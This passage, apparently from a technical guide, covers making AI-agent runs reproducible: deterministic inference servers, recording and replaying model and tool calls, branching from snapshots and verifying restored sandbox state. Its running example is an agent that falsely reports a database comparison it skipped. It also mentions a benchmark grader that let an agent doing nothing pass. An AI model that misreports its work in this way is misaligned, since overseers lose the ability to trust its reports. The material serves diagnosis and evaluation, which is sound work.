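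Xin and colleagues found a flaw in how SGLang samples with a seed. A request's output changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. The output stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. The tester should therefore avoid running greedy and sampled branches on the same SGLang server at the same time.

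The overhead of deterministic mode depends heavily on the version, the model and the load. *BlockLock* (2026), which proposes a different method described below, also measured vLLM's deterministic mode. The table compares each deterministic mode with the same server's ordinary mode.

| Date and source | Server | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, LMSYS | SGLang | Qwen3-8B on one H200, FlashInfer and FA3 | 24–46% more time, 34% on average |
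| January 2026, Gond and colleagues | SGLang | Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 | 24–36% lower throughput |
| November 2026, Xin and colleagues | SGLang | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s | 1.59–6.34 times the latency per token |
| November 2026, Xin and colleagues | vLLM | The same two models and GPUs | 2.83–10.3 times the latency per token |
| November 2026, *BlockLock* | vLLM | Qwen3-8B and 14B, four requests at a time | More than twice the latency |

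Xin and colleagues got the later figures using larger models on several GPUs. Their highest figures come from tests where requests arrived faster than the deterministic server could handle them, so the queue kept growing. The later figures therefore don't show that the modes have become slower. A tester can avoid a growing queue by limiting how many branches run at once.

Much of this slowdown may be unnecessary. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server switches between kernels, or between settings of the same kernel, as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that control this choice. After they tuned those values for each load, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving. The tester would have to save the values with her snapshot, because different values can produce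 different text.

### LLM-42: generate first, check afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. In Gond and colleagues' earlier example, a server handling eleven requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one of them required a repeatable answer, because SGLang had to use its slower kernels for all eleven. That was an early version of SGLang's deterministic mode. Xin and colleagues found a newer version 1.76 times as fast, so the drop may now be smaller.

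Gond and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, proposed LLM-42 in January 2026 as an alternative. It uses the ordinary kernels and corrects their output:

1. The server processes each prompt separately from other requests, which makes the first token repeatable.
2. It generates the next tokens, for example 32 of them, in ordinary batches of changing size.
3. The same model recomputes those tokens in a single pass. This pass always has the same number of tokens, with padding if necessary, so the order of addition is always the same.
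4. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point and discards the rest. It then resumes from there.
5. It replaces the stored keys and values with the recomputed ones. Otherwise, small differences in the cache could change later tokens even if all the tokens so far were correct.

The user receives only tokens that have passed the check.

This works because mismatches are rare. In the earlier comparison of 350 chat requests, some of the 512-token replies were identical from beginning to end. When Gond and colleagues ran LLM-42 itself, more than half of the requests needed no rollback.

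With a window of 32 tokens, the server had to regenerate 6.8 percent of its tokens after mismatches. With a window of 256, it had to regenerate 46.4 percent, because one mismatch can waste a whole window. But small windows use the GPU inefficiently. Checking them takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a window of 512. LLM-42 therefore checks small windows from several requests together, such as eight windows of 32 tokens. In the test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens per second.

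The version of LLM-42 that Gond and colleagues tested can't reuse cached text from one request to the next, which is a serious drawback for agents. If each step of the migration adds 500 tokens to the context, a 20-step branch from step 180 would make the server process about 1.9 million prompt tokens, instead of about 100,000 with a prefix cache.

Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with Detent on chat requests. When every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42's median response time was 3.9 to 5.1 times Detent's. Even when only 2 percent had to be repeatable, it was 15 to 20 percent longer than Detent's, although Detent made every request repeatable. LLM-42 had slightly higher throughput than Detent on a fixed set of long documents when no more than a fifth of the requests needed repeatable answers. LLM-42's repeatable replies never changed in 87,916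 comparisons.

### Keeping the batch the same size

CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the shape of the calculation constant by processing each prompt alone and, during generation, padding the batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size, so CoRun has to replace or restrict only a few.

In one test with 32 requests, generating one token for each request took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Across all the workloads that Zhao and colleagues tested in August 2026, CoRun's throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of batch-invariant kernels. *BlockLock*, which also fixes the shape of the batch, added only 5.4 to 6.9 percent to vLLM's ordinary latency.

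This approach suits a tester who always runs the same number of branches at once, for example 32. When she reruns one branch alone, she still has to pad the batch to 32, because a smaller batch could change the order of addition again.

### One request at a time, or higher precision

The simplest method, which needs no special kernels, is to send one request at a time and turn off prefix reuse. Patodiya did this, and every agent run repeated exactly. But handling one request at a time leaves most of the GPU idle during generation, and without prefix reuse the server has to process the whole context at every step, as with LLM-42. That is acceptable for replaying one incident but very slow for 299 branches.

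Another option is to run the model in float32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens in that format, which they estimate takes about twice the memory and computation of a 16-bit one. However, they tested only 32,640 token choices, which rules out only change rates above about 1 in 11,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, if changes were independent, a 2,000-token branch would have a 17 percent chance of diverging. Float32 is a useful fallback when a model has no batch-invariant support, but the tester can't assume that it gives exact replay.

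### Changing the number or type of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't normally give the same output on two GPUs as on four. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, solve this by fixing one order of addition for the whole system. Suppose a sum has eight parts. Their kernels always compute

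((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈))

With two GPUs, each computes half of this expression. With four, each computes one pair, and the GPUs combine the pairs in the same way. The result is the same because only the location of each addition has changed.

Zhang and colleagues ran competition maths problems in 12 setups, with one to eight GPUs and three batch sizes. With ordinary kernels, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different outputs for each problem in the AIME'24 set. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average number of different outputs to 7.87, and adding the fixed tree reduced it to one. Together, the two changes increased the model's response time on four H20 GPUs by 22 to 63 percent.

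Getting identical results on different types of GPU is harder, because their specialised matrix hardware may also round differently. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (September 2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues use kernels that convert 16-bit weights to float32 and add numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. They reported identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU for a model's linear layers, which do its large matrix multiplications. Their method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the previous best. Attention and normalization would also have to match for the model's replies to be identical. Keeping the same type and number of GPUs is easier, if the tester has a choice.

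### Training the model to avoid near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried in November 2026 to change the model instead of the server. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the gap between the top two logits was too small:

L = L₀ + λ × max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

L₀ is the usual training loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and m is the target gap, set to twice the change in the gap that rounding exceeded only once in a thousand choices. If the gap is larger than m, the penalty is zero.

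On school maths problems, this reduced the number of changed tokens from 197 with ordinary fine-tuning to 128. The share of answers that differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on m. The penalty made near-ties rarer but didn't eliminate them, and the improvement didn't carry over to programming problems.

A more basic problem with using this method to replay the migration is that fine-tuning creates a different model. If the false report disappeared, the tester couldn't tell whether the cause was more stable arithmetic or a change in the agent's behaviour. The method makes sense only if the shop is going to use the fine-tuned model anyway.

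### A checklist for a replayable test

The tester should fix and record the following before the live run starts:

- Model: a hash of the weights, their number format, the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) and the template that turns messages into a prompt. A model name isn't enough, because its files can change.
- Server: the exact version of vLLM or SGLang, all its options, the attention backend and, if she uses padding or Detent, the batch size or the fixed values. A container image can hold most of this, and should include the compiled GPU code that Ronan found could affect replies.
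- Hardware and libraries: the type and number of GPUs, the driver, and the versions of PyTorch, CUDA (NVIDIA's programming platform) and cuDNN.
- Cache: whether prefix reuse is on, and what the cache held when the run began. The safest choice is a setup in which cached and recomputed text give identical scores. Otherwise, she should turn reuse off, or clear the cache and repeat the same requests in the same order.
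- Sampler: the temperature, any limits on which tokens it can choose, and a separate seed for each request. Other requests on the server should use the same sampling method.
- Log: the token identifiers of every prompt and reply, and the log-probability of each generated token. Text alone is not enough, because the same text can sometimes be split into different tokens. Log-probabilities can reveal a numerical difference long before it changes a word.

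She should then test the server with a long request similar to the one at step 180. She can send it twice on its own, then alongside other requests, after a restart, and with and without a cached prefix. Xin and colleagues compare the exact log-probabilities of the first 16 tokens in tests like these. If the log-probabilities differ in any test, the server isn't ready for exact replay, even if the text is the same every time.

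## Replaying recorded outputs when the model cannot be fixed

If the shop's agent runs on a hosted model, the tester controls almost nothing on that checklist. The provider chooses the hardware, the kernels and the batches, and can change them without telling her. She can still replay a past run exactly if she recorded the model's outputs, but she can answer fewer questions with a recording than with a server whose outputs are repeatable.

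### What the provider decides

As of late 2026, a tester can't rely on greedy decoding with two Claude models. Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject a request that sets a temperature, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. On Amazon's cloud, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only a temperature of 1.0, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Where a provider accepts a seed, it may not help. The hosted model that Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested repeated none of its four comparable replies.

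Recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that users get either a summary written by a different model or no text at all, never the raw text. They also get an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness has to send back with later requests. On Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other models, nobody can turn the reasoning off. The trajectory of the migration would contain the false report and perhaps a summary of the reasoning behind it, but that summary might leave out the agent's decision to skip the comparison.

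The encrypted copy also limits which experiments the tester can run. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that ties each piece of reasoning to the instructions, tools and messages that came before it. If she deletes the error message at step 150 and leaves steps 151 to 179 as they were, the service returns an error unless she has set it to drop all the reasoning after step 150 instead. If the agent then behaves differently, the cause could be the missing message or the missing reasoning.

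She could remove the same reasoning from both versions, but then neither would match the live run. It is cleaner to branch at step 150 itself, replace the tool result there and let the agent continue. No later reasoning exists yet, so there is nothing for the check to reject. Each branch is then 50 steps long instead of 20.

The check covers every account on Fable 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. In a support article with the same title, Anthropic explains that a user could otherwise edit the text before a piece of reasoning, get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning, and then train another model on it.

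Reasoning from Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If the shop sends its log to an outside tester who replays it from an unlinked account, the service drops the reasoning without an error and the agent continues without it. The response lists any dropped reasoning, so the harness should check that list before it counts a branch.

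If the tester ran the model on her own server, she could supply the first half of the progress report and let the model finish it, to find the word after which the false claim became likely. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, those models return an error if a request contains a partly written answer or tries to force a particular tool call. She can therefore ask the agent to run the comparison but can't make it do so.

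Providers eventually retire their models. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November. AWS expects to keep Fable 5.1 until at least September 2027. Once a model is gone, even a perfect snapshot doesn't let anyone sample a new continuation from step 180.

### One model name, three kinds of hardware

A model can change in practice while its name stays the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises an example from August and September 2025. Anthropic was serving Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and three separate faults made some replies worse:

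- A routing error related to the context window affected 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days and of Sonnet 4 for about nine.
- A bug in the compiler that prepares code for TPUs affected how Haiku 3.5 selected its most probable tokens, for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that one of the Sonnet 4 faults lasted from 5 August to 4 September. For most of that time the fault affected only a small share of requests, so two runs on the same afternoon could have differed because of it alone.

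Suppose the migration had run during that worst hour. If the router had chosen a server independently for each request, a 20-step stretch would have had a 97 percent chance of including at least one faulty reply. If the router had kept each conversation on one server, the fault would have affected fewer runs but many more steps in each. Either way, a tester who restored step 180 in late September would have tested a repaired system, and might have concluded that the false report was a rare accident.

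The harness can change too. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The model service was unaffected. A tester who uses a vendor's harness should record its version and turn off automatic updates.

### Recording at the boundaries

The fallback is to apply rr's method around the harness. During the live run, a recorder logs each model request with its complete reply, and each tool call with its result. To replay the run, the tester restarts the harness, and the recorder returns the logged replies and results up to a step she chooses. From there, the harness makes real calls again.

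Up to that step, the agent's text is identical to the original whatever the temperature or hardware, even if the provider has since retired the model. But because no model runs, the replay doesn't show what the model would do if it ran again. The log would look the same whether the false report had a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of occurring.

The log has to contain whole requests, including the encrypted reasoning. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature that keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers, so a harness that uses it sends only new messages. Because the servers delete the conversation within an hour of its last use, the recorder has to assemble the full history itself.

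Replaying a log also doesn't rebuild the environment. As Luan, Yu and colleagues point out in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), returning the stored success message for a write doesn't perform the write. If a tester replayed 179 steps from the log into a new sandbox, the harness's history would show that thousands of orders had moved, but the database would be empty. To continue live from step 180, the tester also needs the snapshot.

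She should also confirm that the recorder intercepts tool calls. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that replayed ten recorded runs with stored model replies. None of the ten called the model, but only two finished. The system's code for replaying tool results was never switched on, so every tool call went to the live environment. In the migration, a complete replay with live tool calls would send the refund from step 190 to the payment service again.

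### Testing new code against an old run

Suppose the shop adds a check to its harness that blocks a progress report if it describes a comparison missing from the trajectory. The shop can test whether the check would have stopped this report without running the model again, because the model's reply is already in the log.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, built a tool for this kind of test. It works as follows:

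1. The developer marks each boundary, meaning each place where the program calls the model, calls a tool or decides which part of the agent acts next.
2. During the live run, Chronicle saves the input and output of every call, numbered by name. The third call to the boundary "agent" becomes agent[3].
3. For the test, the developer picks the calls that should run live with the new code. Chronicle answers all the others from the record.
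4. An assertion checks what happened, for example whether the new code refused the action.

For the migration, the tester would reuse the recorded model replies and tool results and run only the new check. If the check works, it rejects the report.

Chronicle returns the stored replies for each boundary in order, so the third call gets the third reply. If the new code makes an extra call or leaves one out, the counts no longer match and the replay stops with an error. The count doesn't detect when two calls to the same boundary swap places, and on its own it wouldn't detect a call with different arguments. Chawla and Koul suggest adding a fingerprint of the order of calls. A developer can also forget to mark a boundary, in which case that call runs live and the count doesn't cover it.

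The tests of Chronicle used six recorded incidents: a refund equal to the order number, a payment in the wrong currency, an oversized share sale, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In the share sale, the customer asked to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Each agent had only three steps: a model call, a tool call and a second model call. Chronicle reused the recorded reply for the first step and ran the other two live.

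In all six cases, the test failed with the original tool and passed with the corrected one. A test that replayed every recorded result, including the tool's, failed with both versions because it reused the old unsafe result regardless of what the new code did.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Chronicle's tests detected 51 of them. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from those recordings could have detected them. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, and the tools still blocked the unsafe action. A test built from a recorded incident covers only one input, so a check that catches this false report may still miss the next one if the agent words it differently.

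Chronicle's full replays showed no differences when repeated 20 times. This confirms that the recorder works, but the models in the benchmark were fixed scripts, so the result isn't evidence about hosted models. Chronicle can't yet record tool calls that run in parallel. It also doesn't reproduce recorded exceptions, so if a payment lookup failed with an exception in the live run, the replay would not repeat that failure.

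### Redrawing one step at a time

To find out why the agent made the false report, the tester needs new replies from the model. She can get these from a hosted model without a seed or temperature setting, because she only has to send the same request many times. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the recorded steps before step k, changes something at step k and runs the agent forward many times. The change can be to sample the agent's action again, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model. The method then compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

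Redrawing changes nothing except the model's random choice. For a run that ended badly, its effect is

E(k) = 1 − P(bad outcome | redraw from step k)

Redrawing from step k can have a large effect even when a later step was the cause. Suppose the agent decides at step 172 to skip the comparison, which it does 30 percent of the time, and always makes the false report after skipping it. Redrawing from step 172 removes the report in 70 percent of continuations. So does redrawing from step 100, because those continuations reach step 172 and make that decision again. Redrawing from step 173 or later has no effect.

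Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, here step 172, and calls it the point of commitment. The answer can depend on how many continuations the tester runs. If redrawing from step 178 would prevent the report 2 percent of the time, there is a 36 percent chance that none of 50 continuations would prevent it, but at least one of 1,000 almost certainly would. Detecting that small effect would move the point of commitment to step 178, although the decision at step 172 matters far more.

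Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose it skips the comparison and also fails to reread its notes before reporting, and each mistake has a 30 percent chance of recurring when its step is redrawn. Redrawing either step alone prevents the failure 70 percent of the time, and redrawing both prevents it 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.3²). Adding the separate effects gives 1.4 instead of 0.91 because it double-counts the cases where redrawing either step would have worked. Shah divides the 0.91 using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every combination of the other steps being kept or redrawn. This gives each step a share of 0.455. On a synthetic example with the same total, the program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that didn't matter.

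Shah tested the method only on small synthetic models with a known cause, and the demonstrations with agents used simulated tools. Starting with synthetic models is sensible, since nobody knows the true cause of a real agent's failure, but these tests don't show how many continuations a 200-step run would need.

### Repairs and lucky reruns

A change to the agent's instructions is harder to judge than a change to the code, because the model has to run again and the failure may disappear by chance, as in the earlier example of the ten rerun migrations.

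Luan and colleagues measured how much this matters. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a hosted service at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. In each failed run, human annotators marked the earliest step where someone could have corrected the error.

The SymTrace tool restarts the agents and checks that each request matches the log in both position and content before it returns a stored result. The replay stops at the first mismatch. At the marked step, SymTrace stops returning stored results and runs the agents live. The recorded part matched in all 1,608 replays. The original failure then recurred 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent when the task ran again from the start. An AI judge decided whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its decisions found five clear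 errors.

Even with an identical history and a temperature of zero, about one replay in five did not end in the same failure. The environment caused some of these mismatches. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but rate-limited the replayed one. Most replays also had little to reuse, with 71 percent reusing only two or three recorded events. When replays reused nine or more, their advantage over a full rerun grew to about 26 percentage points, which suggests that replay would help more with a run as long as the migration.

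The next table shows how often each repair method led to a successful run.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run the whole task again | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Run it again and ask the agents to reflect on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Run it again with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay to the last step, general advice | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay to a random step, general advice | 1 | 3.7% |
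| Replay to a suspicious step, advice about the symptom found there | 1 | 20.1% |

Feedback on the failed answer worked no better than retrying without it. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Some reruns also passed without fixing the original failure. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never found the data, but in one rerun they guessed 30 percent from general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

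The last method's advantage is too large to be chance, but the method combined a better choice of step with more specific advice, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also didn't resample the same suspicious step without advice, which would have been the most direct comparison. Some of the 20 percent may be failures that a second attempt at that step would have avoided anyway.

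For the migration, the tester should therefore run one set of branches with the new instruction and another without it, and compare how often the false report appears. With Fable 5.2, she should add the instruction as the latest message. If she edits the original instructions instead, the service rejects or drops all the reasoning in the log.

### Where the recording runs out

A recording is valid only as long as the agent makes the requests it contains. As with the stored payment responses described earlier, a branch that runs the missing comparison makes a request that isn't in the log. If the harness returns the stored result for the next step anyway, the agent could ask about payments and receive a list of files.

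Some harmless differences make a request look new. If a harness puts today's date in the instructions, a strict comparison will fail on every call, so the recorder has to leave such fields out. Matching requests by their text alone causes the opposite problem. The agent may use the same query to count the orders in the new database at steps 90 and 170, but the right answer has changed in between, so SymTrace checks the position too.

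Replaying a log with a different model is especially risky. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes testing a new model by giving it the recorded tool results from old investigations and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions. The test makes no live calls, but it assumes that the new model's own tool calls would have retrieved the same information.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested that assumption with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The experiment included about 900 runs and used two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, both at temperature zero. Gonuguntla stopped each run after 30 or 70 percent of its steps, rebuilt the environment by repeating the recorded commands, and continued with either the other model or, as a control, the same one. Of the 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99 percent ended with the same success or error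 code as in the original run, although this doesn't show that their output was the same.

The table shows the average share of the original run's remaining actions that a branch repeated before it first did something else.

| Switch | Same model continues | Other model takes over |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small to large, after 30% of the run | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Small to large, after 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
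| Large to small, after 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Large to small, after 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, about three quarters of the branches differed from the log at the first action, so it stopped being useful almost immediately. Runs can also depart from the log when the model stays the same, as they did in the controls. The small model's weights were in an 8-bit format that made its server much less repeatable, and more than 90 percent of its control branches eventually departed from the log.

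Gonuguntla then predicted the result of each switch from logs alone, using the second model's own recorded run on the same task. The predictions matched the live results 97 to 100 percent of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They were wrong in all five cases where a success was either predicted or observed, missing three real successes and predicting two that never happened. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases. With so few successes, this is weak evidence about final scores, and stronger models might give a different result. The evidence about actions is much better, because the switched branches departed further from the log than the controls in all six pairs of runs.

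A tester can still use a log to compare models one step at a time. If she sends a new model the recorded history up to step 180, the history is real and the model's first reply is a sample of what it does at that step. Some of the recorded reasoning may be missing, because Anthropic drops Fable 5.2's reasoning when a conversation moves to any model other than Mythos 5.2. If the reply contains a tool call that isn't in the log, she has to stop the branch, run the call in a restored environment, or use one of the simulated services described earlier.

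## Checking that a restored state matches the original

Before the tester branches from step 180, she needs evidence that the restored sandbox behaves like the one the agent was using. A restore can fail without an error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, the running program kept using the data it already had in memory. They noticed the failure only because they compared the restored data with the original.

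If a snapshot misses an agent's last write, the history will report a change that the database doesn't contain, and this mismatch can change what the agent does. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents in 65 AppWorld tasks just after a successful database write and had two models continue. The models completed 49 percent of the tasks, but only 28 percent when the researchers set the database back to just before the write and left the success message in the history. Having to repeat the write explains little of the drop, because the models completed 45 percent when the history correctly said that the write had failed. That failure message also stated that no data had changed, which may have helped.

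### Comparing a restored copy with the live run

The restoration check replaces the model with a fixed script, so that any difference must come from the environment:

1. Run the migration as usual and pause it at step 180.
2. Save a snapshot.
3. Let the paused original continue under the script.
4. Restore the snapshot elsewhere and run the same script there.
5. Compare every tool result in order, then the final files and database, and finally the grader's verdict.
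6. Repeat this for many saved states.

The script should use everything the agent might use. For the migration, it could count the orders, wait for the copying job's next batch, open and cancel a database transaction, and pick 50 random orders. A script that only reads files would pass even if the restore had lost the database server. As with parallel branches, each continuation needs its own copy of the payment service.

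Because the script takes over from the agent, the tester has to use rehearsal runs to check that the restored state matches the original. For the run that contains the false report, she can use the recorded commands from steps 180 to 200 as the script and compare the new results with the logged ones. *SecondChance* also checks tool outputs, database values and hashes after each restore, before the model acts.

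Pakhomov and colleagues require five copies restored from one snapshot and one live continuation to end in the same state with the same grade. Comparing only the restored copies would be easier, but whatever the snapshot omits is missing from all five, so they can agree with each other and still differ from the live run, as happened in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment.

The tester also has to confirm that her comparison can detect differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did this with the 45 single-field changes mentioned earlier, such as raising a counter by one or deleting the last message. But every changed field was part of the snapshot, so this test can't reveal state that the snapshot leaves out. To test for that, she can disturb the restored copy in other ways, for example by drawing one extra random number or stopping the copying job. If the two continuations still match, the script doesn't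 exercise that part of the environment.

### What a clean result rules out

The earlier calculation for branches that show no failure also works for restores that show no mismatch. After n independent states without a mismatch, the highest mismatch rate m that is still possible, at one-sided 95 percent confidence, is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 24 states, this gives 11.7 percent, so about one restore in nine could be wrong even after a check with no mismatches. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give 14 percent for the same result because they use a two-sided limit. To rule out a mismatch rate of 5 percent, the tester again needs 59 clean results.

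If one of the 24 states doesn't match, the limit rises to 18.3 percent. It is better to find the cause, fix it and start a new count, since the old results come from a restore method she no longer uses. The count should also include restores that crash.

The tested states must also be independent and similar to those she will branch from. Pakhomov and colleagues found no mismatch in 200 states from AgentCE-Bench, which by this formula gives an upper limit of 1.5 percent on the mismatch rate. But those states came from 153 tasks, and two states from the same task may fail for the same reason. Counting tasks instead of states raises the limit to 1.9 percent. On AppWorld they checked only 20 states, so the limit is 13.9 percent.

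### Checking a failure rate

To estimate a failure rate from a restored state, a tester needs outcomes to be as likely from that state as from the original. Before testing this, she chooses an outcome to measure, such as a false report within 20 steps, and sets a margin for the largest difference in its rate she would accept. She then runs the model many times from each state. The restore passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

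A restored state can differ from the original even when a test finds no significant difference. Suppose the false report appears in one of 20 live continuations and three of 20 restored ones. That difference isn't significant, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly −8 to +28 percentage points, so the false report could still be much more common in continuations from the restored state.

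If both states have the same failure rate p and the margin is δ, the number of continuations needed from each state for an 80 percent chance of passing is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

This uses a 90 percent interval, the usual choice for equivalence tests. With a 5 percent failure rate and a margin of five points, n is about 330. That margin is loose for such a rare failure, because a restored state could fail almost twice as often as the original and still pass. A margin of two points requires about 2,000 continuations from each state. For success rates between 40 and 60 percent, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that a five-point margin needs about 1,500 independent pairs.

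A live run can continue only once, so this check requires hundreds of complete migrations. The tester can save each migration at step 180, let it finish, and restore its snapshot once. This compares average rates, so errors in opposite directions at different states could cancel out. The scripted check requires much less computation and should come first, because a restore that loses a process or a random stream will often fail it within a few states.

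### An audit of 71 failed AppWorld runs

The number of restores that pass depends heavily on what the tester compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by a GPT-4o agent and executed the recorded code again in a new copy of the environment, without a model.

They did this in two ways. One used the run's declared settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, including a random seed of 123. The other also reset Python's random generator to that seed before each recorded interaction. They ran each method twice per run, in separate processes, for 284 attempts in total. They accepted a run only if the printed output, the database changes before grading, and the grader's verdict and test counts matched the archive both times.

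They accepted 42 runs with the declared settings and 68 with the resets, including the same 42. The table shows how these counts change under weaker requirements.

| What has to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the 26-run gap came from login tokens. AppWorld picks each token's expiry time at random, so a different random number changes the token in the printed output. Of the 30 runs with at least two logins, one passed with the declared settings and 27 passed with the resets. The other 41 runs passed under both.

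Liu and Lu had stopped 25 runs at the first output that didn't match. When they let those runs continue, 24 ended with the right database and verdict, which reduced the gap to four. The other run didn't finish within the time limit under either method, so nobody knows whether its final state matches.

The remaining four were real differences in the phone app's data, including its password-reset codes, although the verdicts matched. A matching verdict is weak evidence that the state was restored correctly, because all 71 runs had failed and a replay can fail again for many reasons.

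Differences in printed tokens can still matter, because these replays executed fixed code, whereas a live agent reads the output and may react to it. Resetting the random number generator is also not a good general method. It makes every interaction start with the same random numbers, and Liu and Lu don't know whether the original harness did this.

### States that passed and then behaved differently

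Liu and Lu then took one run that both methods had reproduced, in which the agent had logged in 20 times. The two restored copies matched in output, database contents and verdict. The researchers added new actions to see whether the copies would still match.

First, both copies requested a password-reset code with identical arguments. Both calls returned the same response, but the copies stored different codes because their random generators were at different positions. When the researchers gave both generators the same seed just before the call, the stored data matched. Both results held in two repetitions. Either code would work for the user, so this difference would prevent an exact replay but might not affect a failure rate.

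The second test used the login tokens. The logins had all produced the same token with the resets, as in the archived log, but 20 different tokens with the declared settings. Comparing the output couldn't reveal this difference because the program printed only the first token. In the test, each copy logged out with its current token, then tried to read data and add a playlist with the first token.

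In the copy with a single token, logging out had cancelled that token, so the service refused both requests. In the other copy, the first token still worked and the playlist appeared. The service kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing the databases had not revealed the difference. When the researchers logged both copies out with the first token, the service refused both copies' requests. When they logged both out with a different token, both copies' requests succeeded, although the researchers lost one of the two repetitions of that control to a technical fault.

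One run isn't enough to tell how often accepted states later behave differently. Liu and Lu also replayed 12 runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and found no differences, but about three quarters of those calls were simple file operations. Comparing every call's arguments as well as the printed output might have exposed the token problem in advance.

The tester should report what she compared, when she compared it and which later actions the check supports. If her script queried the order tables and read files, a match supports branches in which the agent only does those things and writes its report, but not branches in which it logs out of the payment service or creates a refund with a random identifier. She can add those actions to the script and repeat the check.

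Whether a small difference matters also depends on what the agent does next. Pakhomov and colleagues reran the recorded code of 1,040 continuations, and each got the same grade as before. Three of the final databases differed, but only in a randomly chosen delivery time. That difference is harmless unless the agent later searches for orders by delivery time.

### When grading changes the state

Running the grader can change what a tester exports afterwards. If Liu and Lu had exported the database changes after grading, they would have accepted only 35 runs instead of 42 with the declared settings, and 58 instead of 68 with the resets. Grading left the agent's database intact, but the old AppWorld version they used redirected its export function to another database during grading, so the exported files described the wrong data. Keeping a direct reference to the agent's database before grading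 corrected all ten affected runs with resets. A tester can also export before grading or run the grader in a separate process.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a more damaging case in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. Its grader finds the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution, then leaves the result in place. The grader's first result is correct, and the benchmark's own software never reads the database again. But Chen's harness scored each run after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution. Even an agent that did nothing but say goodbye passed the database check.

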